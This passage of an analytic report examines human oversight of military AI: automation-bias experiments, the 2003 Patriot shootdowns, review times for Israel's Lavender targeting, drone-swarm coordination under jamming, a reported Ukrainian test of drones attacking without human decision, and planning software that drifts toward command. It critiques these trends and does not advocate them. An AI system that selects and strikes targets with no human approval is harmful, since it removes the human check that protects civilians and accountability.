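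Cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. West Point's teaching about AI may explain some of this, but so may its selection of students or the fact that the comparison group took the survey three years earlier. The experiment can't separate these causes. Cadets also lack the experience of long-serving officers.

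The groups hardly differed in undue distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the others in 45.1%. This measure counts everyone who did not switch answers after correct advice as rejecting it. Judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so the true rate is probably much lower.

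People did far worse when they could not look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed 135 participants eight images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol and then decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A humanlike robot disagreed with half of their answers at random. When it did, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance.

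Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting, and they gave participants no feedback that might have shown that the robot was useless. Still, the difference between their results and the cadets' fits a pattern in medicine, where people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An officer who sees only an icon may be in a situation more like the robot experiment than the aircraft test.

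Professionals can also make mistakes with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

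Another medical experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), found a smaller effect. People reading X-ray images became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, advice improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. But in targeting, that average would count a missed mortar and a strike on a family as one error each, and no commander should weigh them equally.

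Better software can also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, software errs on 10% of targets and a wary reviewer catches half of the errors, so 5% of nominations are wrongly approved. An improved version errs on 2%, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only a tenth of the errors. Wrong approvals fall to 1.8% because the software is better, but the commander may still be relying on a human check that now catches very little.

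### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks and can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Early on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. All three airmen in the two planes died.

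In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed its radar in response. Fox News reported that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot a substantial success because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two friendly aircraft it shot down made up 18% of its eleven kills, the same share of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

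Both people and machines failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe errors in the automated tracking and the friend-or-foe identification system, and an established practice of leaving the equipment on its automated settings. According to a US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, so their skills in following all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". A British minister blamed the Tornado's loss on a system error linked to its own identification equipment. The Register (2004) also quoted a description of the American crew as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" and short of equipment that could have helped it recognize the plane.

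Human approval could have saved these aircraft only if someone had reason to doubt the icon on the screen. The crews learned what was in the air largely from the system that had made the mistake, and their training had not prepared them to question it, so a few more seconds with the same screen might not have helped.

### How long did officers review Lavender's targets?

The most disputed case of quick approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender uses machine learning to score residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. It apparently learns from data on known suspects and looks for other people with similar traits. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that frequent changes of address or phone number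 could raise a person's score, though people who flee bombing change both.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and they put its error rate at roughly 10%. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, which would not have caught the men who were wrongly marked.

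The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. The directives and the unnamed officers' account could both be accurate, because the directives set out what analysts should do, while the officers described what they said happened in the first weeks of the war.

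The Washington Post investigation reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, another AI tool for finding targets, took between three minutes and five hours. Two sources said that at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence required for a Lavender target from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

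Kahn and colleagues conclude from this investigation that reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. That conclusion seems too strong, since the same investigation described cases with almost no checking. The 20-second figure is best read as one officer's account of his own practice. Review times probably differed between units and periods, and outsiders can't tell how common the shortest reviews were.

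Staff numbers alone did not force anyone to decide in seconds. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target center early in the war. If each had spent eight hours a day only on Lavender's names, they could have given an hour to each of 37,000 people in about 15 days. It would have taken longer in practice because they also had other targets to vet. Abraham's sources also said the military tracked people and bombed them once they had entered their homes, usually at night. An analyst could have looked at a man's file again while the military waited for him to come home.

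### When approval costs speed

Advocates of greater autonomy argue that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. This is true when a review takes much of the available time and nobody can do it earlier. Missile defense is the clearest case. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. A 40-second review takes nearly half of that, and reviewing four missiles one after another would take 160 seconds.

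People can still decide in advance when the automatic mode is on, which directions it covers and when to turn it off for returning aircraft. Both planes lost in 2003 were returning from missions their own side had ordered. But limiting the automatic mode to missiles helps only if the system recognizes missiles correctly, which it may not do.

If jamming cuts the radio link after an operator has chosen a truck as the target, the drone can finish the attack by itself, and the approval causes no delay. But the operator can no longer call off the attack if a child walks into view. A drone that must find its own target after losing contact can't get approval at all. Under a strict approval rule it would have to turn back, so a force facing heavy jamming would give up attacks that a less restrained enemy could make.

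In many other attacks, the review is short compared with the other steps. A drone that flies 20 kilometers at 100 kilometers per hour needs 12 minutes to arrive, and the operator can launch it first and review the target during the flight. Planning leaves more time for review. An officer who spent five minutes checking a course of action from the DASH 3 tools would still finish in about a third of the time that people typically took to write one. In the 2026 war against Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven system reportedly got targeting information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ten more minutes of checking would use up only a small part of the time saved.

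Mobile artillery falls in between. If a gun fires and drives off within three minutes, the attacker probably has time for a 40-second review but not a 20-minute queue. A commander who loses such targets may blame human approval when the cause is a shortage of reviewers.

Approval adds delay, and reviewers sometimes reject good targets. But firing sooner gains nothing if the target is a decoy, and a wrong attack wastes a munition, may reveal the attacker's position and may kill friendly troops.

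### Helping reviewers catch more

Training is the most common remedy. The West Point results suggest that it can help, but cadets were not randomly assigned to receive it, and those who did showed no less undue distrust than the comparison group. The Patriot crews had trained extensively, but for the wrong threat. Skills may also fade as software takes over more of the work. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, warns that commanders who rely on an AI adviser will gradually lose practice in the core skills of command.

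People can carry an AI's mistakes into their own later work. Warning them about AI error reduced this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), where participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong recommendations on certain samples, and then worked without it. Explanations from the AI are less dependable than warnings. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

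Participants in the robot experiment decided before they saw the AI's answer and still deferred to it, so asking people to decide first is not enough on its own. Independent evidence looks more promising because it gives the reviewer a reason to disagree. Israel's two-source rule followed this principle until the military relaxed it, and a proposed American law would require non-AI confirmation of targets. Reviewers also need to know which evidence came from AI. The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not have known when to be suspicious.

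A 2026 article on The Cove proposes procedures for applying these ideas when an officer has 90 seconds to authorize a strike. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The article gives no test results for these procedures.

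It also proposes a second reviewer for the riskier strikes. If each of two people misses one error in five and they judge independently, together they miss only one in 25. But if both look at the same photograph and the second knows that the first approved, they may catch hardly more errors than one person would. A second review also adds considerable work. In the twenty-drone example, reviewing every target twice would keep three operators busy 89% of the time. If only one target in ten needed a second review, such as those near houses, two operators could do all the reviews and each would be busy 73% of the time.

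## Drone swarms under one operator

In the twenty-drone example, each drone reported separately to a single operator, who fell further behind every minute. In a swarm, the drones divide the work among themselves, so one person can direct the whole group without having to fly or schedule each drone. But the targets are as hard to judge as before, and the operator may now have to judge several at once.

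### Swarms and salvos

In a drone swarm, when the enemy shoots down one drone, another takes over its task. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, calls a hundred drones on preset routes a large salvo rather than a swarm, even if they all take off together. If one of them is lost, its target goes unhit. Russia's raids with hundreds of long-range Shahed drones are salvos in this sense. They mix attack drones with decoys at varied heights to overload air defenses, but there is no public evidence that the drones reassign targets after losses.

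Simple coordination between weapons is older than modern AI. Britain's Brimstone antitank missile entered service more than 20 years ago, and troops can fire it in salvos in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next highest, and so on, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones hidden inside Russia to strike bomber bases thousands of kilometers from the front. Just Security reports that operators selected the targets on their screens, and that each drone could adjust its path and finish the attack if it lost the radio signal. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defense think tank, calls the operation "swarm-like". Militarnyi says it was not a swarm, because the coordination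 came from 18 months of human planning and the drones did not act as a group.

RUSI prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for most of what armies now call swarming. Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, uses a much narrower definition, in which every member of a true swarm has full information about all the others and can act without a leader (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). Much of the disagreement about whether swarms are already being used in combat comes from these different definitions.

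### How three drones divide a search

Suppose three drones have to search a farm, a quarry and a wood, and they bid for each area. In this example, a bid is the flight time in minutes, and the lowest bid wins. Each drone's software lists the best bid so far for each area and the drone that made it.

| | Farm | Quarry | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone C | 7 | 9 | 4 |

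Each drone first bids for its nearest area, so A and B bid for the farm and C bids for the wood. The drones then exchange bids. A's bid of 2 for the farm is lower than B's 3, so B withdraws. C's bid of 4 for the wood is also lower than B's 9, but no drone has bid for the quarry, so B takes it at 8. All three lists now match, although no central computer assigned the areas. If A crashes and stops transmitting, the other two can treat the farm as free and bid again.

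This plan takes 14 minutes of total flying time. A planner with the whole table would send A to the quarry and B to the farm, which would reduce the total to 10 minutes, and the last drone would reach its area after four minutes instead of eight. Bidding lets the group do without a central planner, but it can produce a worse plan. One standard bidding method guarantees a division without conflicts that achieves at least half the best possible total value, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

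That guarantee depends on messages arriving. If B never receives A's bid, both drones fly to the farm and neither searches the quarry. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots dividing ten targets by several methods. A version of the standard bidding method settled on a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in only nine of 100 when half of the messages were lost.

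Two other methods reached a stable plan in all 100 trials even then. In one, each robot works out the whole division of targets by itself from the positions of the robots and targets, so there are no bids to lose. But all the robots in that test stood still and started with the same correct information. Drones in combat would often have different information about where the others are, and could calculate different plans. In a separate set of simulated missions with faulty links, even the best methods averaged more than one visit to a target that another robot had already reached. For armed drones, that could mean using a second munition on a target that has already been hit.

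Sharing all information among the drones also becomes harder as the swarm grows. Three drones form three pairs, 25 form 300 and 100 form 4,950. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that in early missions, Swarmer's drones overloaded their network by sending one another too much information. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because these networks are hard to enlarge.

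### What the operator still decides

The operator normally sets the area and the type of target, and software plans the routes. Systems differ in whether the operator or the software picks the specific object to attack, and in which of them flies the last stretch.

| Decision | Pilot takes over at the end | Operator selects each target | "Kill box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area and type of target | Operator | Operator | Operator |
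| Routes to the area | Software | Software | Software |
| Which particular object to attack | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Order and timing of strikes | Operator | Software | Software |
| Final approach | Operator | Software | Software |

Ukraine already uses the mildest form of multi-drone control to move supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

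For attacks, Swarmer offers the first two arrangements in the table. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that human pilots either take over to attack or select targets that the drones then strike by themselves. "We want the humans to be in charge," he said in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* (2026). Pasika, a system from another Ukrainian company, sends drones to an area, where they circle until the operator tells them which targets to strike.

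In a British test reported in May 2026, the human operator also gave permission late in the mission. Eight quadcopters took off by themselves in Wales. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armored column, and they carried out a simulated bombing after the operator approved it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). Applied Intuition, the company behind the test, had made more than 200 test flights and was waiting for the British government to decide on further funding. The test shows that a small swarm can stop and wait for approval. However, the published account gives no error rate and does not mention jamming, and the simulated armored column was easier to judge than a target such as a pickup truck near a village.

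In a kill box, drones have permission to strike before anyone has found a target. Kupriienko describes ten drones with orders to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area. He says the person who assigns the task must make sure that no civilians are there, as they would before firing unguided rockets from a Grad launcher. He adds that the drones do not decide independently, because they follow priorities set in advance. Under the Pentagon's definition, though, these drones would be autonomous weapons, because the operator chooses a class of target and the software picks the individual tank.

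Kupriienko's and Fink's accounts may describe different modes of use, but they show that a company can say humans are responsible even when no human has seen the target. The comparison with rockets is also weaker than it looks, because a commander who fires Grads knows that they may hit anything in the area and has a strong reason to check all of it. A commander who relies on drones to tell tanks from tractors may be tempted to assign an area that still contains farms. Drones may also search for much longer than a rocket takes to land, which gives civilians time to drive into the area.

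Watching the swarm can't fully replace these earlier decisions. Kupriienko says an operator can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but with a swarm intervention "becomes impossible". The number of drones one person can supervise depends on the task. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), large sudden increases in swarm size made observers less accurate. An operator nominally on the loop may therefore have little chance to stop a strike once the swarm has begun to attack.

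### Why jamming moves decisions to the drone

Jamming can cut off a drone's satellite navigation, its link to the operator and its links to other drones. Software can make up for some of this loss by using a camera and stored images to help the drone find its way, and by calculating its route on board. Links between neighboring drones often survive longer than the operator's link because they are shorter. A drone 200 meters away is 50 times closer than an operator 10 kilometers away, so at equal power and in open air its signal is about 2,500 times stronger (50²), and a jammer needs much more power to drown it out.

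Some drones can coordinate without radio. The Straits Times reports that Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colors. A red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over the first target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead can move up out of turn, and the drones behind it can follow.

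There is no such substitute for the operator's approval, so the commander must decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses its link to the operator. The drone may return, circle until the link recovers, attack only targets already selected, or search for new ones on its own. Only the last option turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. RUSI notes that programming a group of drones to change route or return when they encounter jamming is not technically difficult.

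Jammed drones can turn back, so jamming does not force anyone to let them choose whom to kill, though turning back means abandoning some attacks. The pressure to let them choose is strongest where jamming is heaviest, which is also where the operator knows least about what the drones will encounter.

### OFFSET and the hundred robots

American researchers tested having one person control a very large swarm before Ukraine began using Swarmer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, started the OFFSET program in 2017 to give small infantry units as many as 250 air and ground robots for operations in cities. Developers wrote "swarm tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, that turned a commander's intent into instructions for the robots (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). The program's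 manager, Timothy Chung, said he wanted to avoid having 100 to 250 soldiers "running around with joysticks" (Steinquest, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021).

In the last of six field experiments, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, robots mapped a mock town and looked for an important target while avoiding simulated enemies. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated their workload from measures such as speech and physical activity, and classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. Both commanders completed their missions, and the researchers concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

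The task left out much of what makes a real attack hard. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and other objects of interest. The robots' cameras could read the tags and software could look them up, so nobody had to distinguish fighters from civilians. The system was designed for a commander with reliable links to the battlefield, though individual robots sometimes lost contact. A central dispatcher assigned many of the tasks, which is simpler than having robots bid for them, but an enemy who destroyed or cut off the dispatcher could have disrupted the whole group.

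A swarm with one commander also needed other people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of OFFSET work, lists five human roles, including a commander, an operator who put the plan into software and field staff who deployed and maintained the robots. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) examines how crowding around a small launch zone kept vehicles from carrying out their tasks.

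OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can assign work to about 100 robots, but much weaker evidence that the same person could judge what those robots find. Its robots read tags, so they could reliably identify which ones stood for civilians. A hundred drones over a village would send back labels and confidence scores, and the commander would again have a queue of them to review.

### How far Ukraine has got

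Ukrainian units began using Swarmer's software in combat in 2024. A typical mission uses one scout drone and two drones carrying explosives. The operator marks the area, then authorizes the attack once the scout has found a target, and the software works out which drone strikes and when, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. If one drone fails, another takes over its task.

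An officer told the Journal that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Kryzhanivska (2025) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that other units had flown up to eight together and that the developers had tested 25. The software cut the team for such a mission from nine people to three: a planner, an operator and a navigator. That is a large saving for an army short of soldiers, but the usual three-drone mission still needs one person per drone.

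Swarmer's figures are far larger. SAN gives a count of more than 10,000 missions, and according to Kryzhanivska, the total since April 2024 had passed 100,000 by May 2026. The officer's unit flew about 100 missions in a year, so it would have taken about 500 such units to reach that total in two years. Use may have grown quickly after the officer spoke. But the company counts missions that used its technology, some of which may not have involved several drones dividing tasks. Swarmer, which sold shares on the Nasdaq in March 2026, also had a commercial interest in a high number.

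Kupriienko's claim that one swarm can include up to 690 drones needs similar care. In Kryzhanivska's 2025 account, 690 was the number of units that could connect to the system at the same time. This is a software limit, and nobody has reported a combat mission with anything close to 690 coordinated drones. Kupriienko also says that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread.

Ukrainian officials describe swarms as less advanced than the company's figures suggest. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told AFP in 2026 that swarms were "in the testing phase", while the deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, said projects were small but growing and mass deployment was possible in the coming years. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells other kinds of drone autonomy, called swarms "totally overhyped". RUSI judges that swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale"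 on Ukraine's battlefields. Militarnyi likewise described Ukrainian deployments in August 2026 as tactical, with three, eight or perhaps 25 drones.

These accounts are mostly consistent. Some units have regularly used small groups of drones that divide a few tasks in combat, but officials can still call the technology a test because most of the army does not have it. The mission counts do not contradict RUSI either, since 100,000 missions with two or three drones each would not include a large swarm. The evidence that coordinated groups of dozens of drones are widely used is weak. In March 2026 Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but The Straits Times says only that swarms may have played a role.

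The more modest form, with one person handling several drones, is spreading faster. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported in August that a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group had assigned a whole raid to a single pilot to save manpower. The cargo flights described by the defense ministry followed in November. According to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), the Russian state corporation Rostec has tested a system in which one operator controls up to ten drones and an onboard neural network assigns the order of attack. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and it offers no evidence beyond the developers' account.

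### Attacks that nobody approved

One Ukrainian test may have gone beyond these arrangements. A report published on June 10, 2026 said that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any human decision, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Another article in the same journal says that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

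The accounts of the test, the deaths and the absence of human control come from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy knows the industry, but he also wants Ukraine to loosen its rules and is building a system of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that officials were discussing with companies how to relax the rules.

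It is also unclear whether the ten drones formed a swarm. If each searched alone after the links were lost, they were ten separate autonomous weapons, not a swarm. The attack would be just as troubling, because an order to destroy everything makes no exception for a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, and without a link nobody could have called the drones off.

The V2U has left more physical evidence because Ukraine has examined captured drones. It found a computer able to run AI software and none of the communication parts needed for operator control, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Euromaidan Press's *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s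 Sumy Oblast* reports that the drone carries only one GPS module, which Ukrainian military intelligence takes as a sign that Russia has given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

A drone without an operator link cannot wait for approval in flight, but it doesn't necessarily pick its own targets, because its crew could have loaded the location or image of a particular building before launch. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the hardware makes autonomous targeting possible if Russia has trained the software well, but cautions that this assessment probably needs a lot of nuance. Observers have also reported V2U drones selecting targets independently, which strengthens the case for autonomous targeting, though it is hard to tell from the ground whether a target was chosen in flight or before launch.

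The evidence that V2Us work as a swarm is weaker. Russia has reportedly used them in groups of two to about six. The claim that they cooperate comes largely from one Ukrainian specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, and Ukrainian intelligence did not address it, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drones' colored wings do suggest some planned division of targets. CSIS's "likely" seems about right for the drone's autonomy, but the swarm claim deserves somewhat less confidence.

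### A tank formation that scatters

In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters in the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. Suppose the formation had ten tanks. At 20 kilometers an hour, each could be almost seven kilometers away, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometers. If the drones search the circle and find twelve tanks, at least two of them were not in the formation.

The software may correctly recognize all twelve objects as tanks and still be wrong to target two of them, because the operator selected ten particular tanks. One of the extra two might belong to a friendly unit, and the other might have a crew trying to surrender. Better tank recognition would not show which ones were in the original formation.

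| What happens after the selection | Does it still cover each tank? |
|---|---|
| A scout drone keeps all ten tanks in view as they scatter | Yes, as to identity |
| The swarm loses sight of them, then finds ten tanks still moving together | Probably, if their direction and timing fit |
| The swarm loses sight of them, then finds single tanks | No, unless something else links each tank to the formation |
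| The order was to attack any tank in the circle | It never covered particular tanks |

The Directive is unclear on this point, so a commander could still argue that the formation was the target wherever it went, and that enemies should not escape a lawful attack by driving apart. That argument is strongest when a drone has tracked each tank continuously.

Continuous tracking shows only that a tank is one of the original targets. The operator approved an attack on ten tanks in an open field, and one of them may now be beside a farmhouse. A strike there could do more harm to civilians and bring a smaller military gain, since a tank hiding alone may no longer threaten the brigade. The operator did not consider the farmhouse when judging proportionality, so someone would have to make that judgment again.

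A commander can prepare for this by attaching conditions to the permission. It might lapse after 30 minutes, beyond a certain line on the map, or when the tanks separate. The drones would then send pictures and wait for a new decision, or turn back if jamming prevents that. These conditions would help keep attacks to the targets the commander originally selected, but the brigade would lose the chance to destroy some real enemy tanks.

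Suppose instead that the swarm carries on and a drone mistakes a bus for a tank. If the drones share what they see, the mistake can spread. If three drones each misidentify the bus 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case out of 8,000 (0.05³). If two of them accept the first drone's label, all three will be wrong in one case out of 20. Kupriienko accepts that mistakes are possible in a swarm, and says testing should reduce them and trace each one to its cause.

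According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible for an unlawful attack on the scattered tanks. Kupriienko argues that, for a kill box, the person who assigns the task remains responsible. That works best where the danger was foreseeable. A commander who knew that the sighting was 20 minutes old, that buses used the road and that the drones would search on their own took a risk and should answer for it. Responsibility is harder to assign if the commander ordered the drones to turn back once the formation split up, but a software fault kept them searching. The developer may then be at fault, or the officers who accepted the software after too little testing, and the operator may have had no working link to stop the attack.

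Investigators would also need to know which drone first applied the wrong label and what the operator saw at the time, but the drone that held that record may have exploded when it hit the bus.

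## From advice to command: AI that directs forces

A drone swarm divides up a task that a person has given it, whereas an AI commander would set the tasks itself, for soldiers as well as drones, and accept the resulting losses. No army is known to have given software that role in combat. But a planning tool can move toward it in small steps, sometimes just through a change of settings, so commanders need a way to tell how close a system is to that role.

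### Five questions

Five questions separate a tactical aid from an AI commander. In this example, a platoon has to take a farm on the far side of a river.

| Question | Tactical aid | AI commander |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | A captain orders the platoon to take the farm | The software decides that the farm is worth taking |
| Who allocates forces? | The lieutenant picks the squad that crosses first | The software picks it, and may take mortars from another platoon to support it |
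| Who accepts losses and civilian risk? | The lieutenant and the captain | The software, by whatever formula it uses |
| How long until a person looks again? | Until the next order | Perhaps until the fight is over |
| Can someone recall the order? | Yes, until the soldiers are committed | Only if someone notices in time |

Accepting losses is the hardest of these to hand over. Someone has to decide whether taking the farm by dawn is worth five likely wounded, or whether mortar fire is acceptable 150 meters from an occupied house. A program may make these decisions with a formula. COA-GPT's formula, for example, gave no weight to civilians. An officer who lets such a program choose accepts the trade-offs of whoever wrote the formula, probably without having seen the formula.

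The answers to the last two questions determine how far a mistake can go. If the software revises its orders every 20 seconds and the captain checks every ten minutes, 30 rounds of orders go out between checks. A squad can turn back before it enters the water, but turning back halfway across may be more dangerous than going on, and nobody can recall a mortar shell once it is fired.

The answers have to be considered together. A program that dispatches supply trucks all day without human approval allocates forces, but it usually puts little at risk, and a radio call can stop a truck. A program that chooses the objective, the squads and the acceptable losses is in command, even if an officer glances at the screen every minute.

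### One river crossing, five levels of delegation

Suppose the lieutenant has three squads, one small drone and some mortar support. The platoon can cross by a footbridge beside a few houses or by an exposed ford 600 meters upstream.

| Level | What the software does | If the lieutenant is too busy to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Shows both crossings and marks where the drone has seen movement | The platoon stays where it is |
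| Recommend | Suggests the ford, with the second squad going first | The platoon stays where it is |
| Act on approval | Drafts orders for the squads, mortars and drone, and sends them when the lieutenant taps "approve" | The platoon stays where it is |
| Act unless vetoed | Sends the same orders after 60 seconds | The second squad enters the river |
| Act alone | Sends the orders at once and changes them during the crossing | The second squad enters the river |

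Even a description can steer the decision. As Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that chooses which sources to query gains decision rights, because its choice determines what information the commander has. If the software keeps the only drone over the bridge, the map will show no enemy at the ford, because nobody has looked there. The lieutenant, though free to choose either crossing, may then wrongly choose the ford.

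An AI that sends out orders once an officer approves them is slightly more convenient than one that only recommends a plan, but it can remove a check on mistakes. When a lieutenant has to explain a plan aloud, the sergeants can object, for example, that a ford is too deep after two days of rain. If the lieutenant can approve the plan with one tap, the order reaches every squad before anyone who knows the river has thought about it.

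When humans have only a veto, soldiers can go into the water because nobody objected, so command of this crossing has largely passed to the software. Under the revised US targeting doctrine, humans and software would have a similar relationship in attacks.

The scope of each approval also matters. Suppose the lieutenant taps "approve" once on an order to take the farm, and the software then directs the platoon for an hour, issuing new orders every 20 seconds. That one tap leads to 180 sets of orders. An army could describe this as action on approval, although the software acts alone for most of the hour.

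### The case for stopping short of command

Military law requires a person who can answer for an order. An army could formally meet that requirement by holding the officer who switched on the AI commander responsible for everything it did, much as it holds officers responsible for their subordinates. But a captain usually knows which lieutenant is reckless, and a lieutenant has a reason for restraint because he can expect to face questions afterwards. Software has no such reason, and the officer would be responsible for 180 sets of orders an hour that no one had time to read.

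Using one program to direct many units can also make them all fail at once. Suppose 30 platoons must each cross a river, and each platoon's leader independently chooses a bad crossing point one time in ten. On average, three platoons get into trouble. If one program chooses for all 30, with the same error rate, and its errors always affect every platoon, then nine times out of ten they all get across, and one time in ten they all get stuck. The average is still three, but a brigade can rescue three platoons, not 30. An enemy who discovers what causes the program to err could also trigger the failure on purpose.

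Human errors aren't independent either. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all spent years training mainly for the wrong threat. An army can correct a program everywhere with one update, much faster than it can retrain thousands of officers. It could also use several different programs, although those trained on similar data may fail in similar ways. The danger of shared error is therefore a matter of degree, and it grows with the number of units that follow the same software's orders before a person reviews them.

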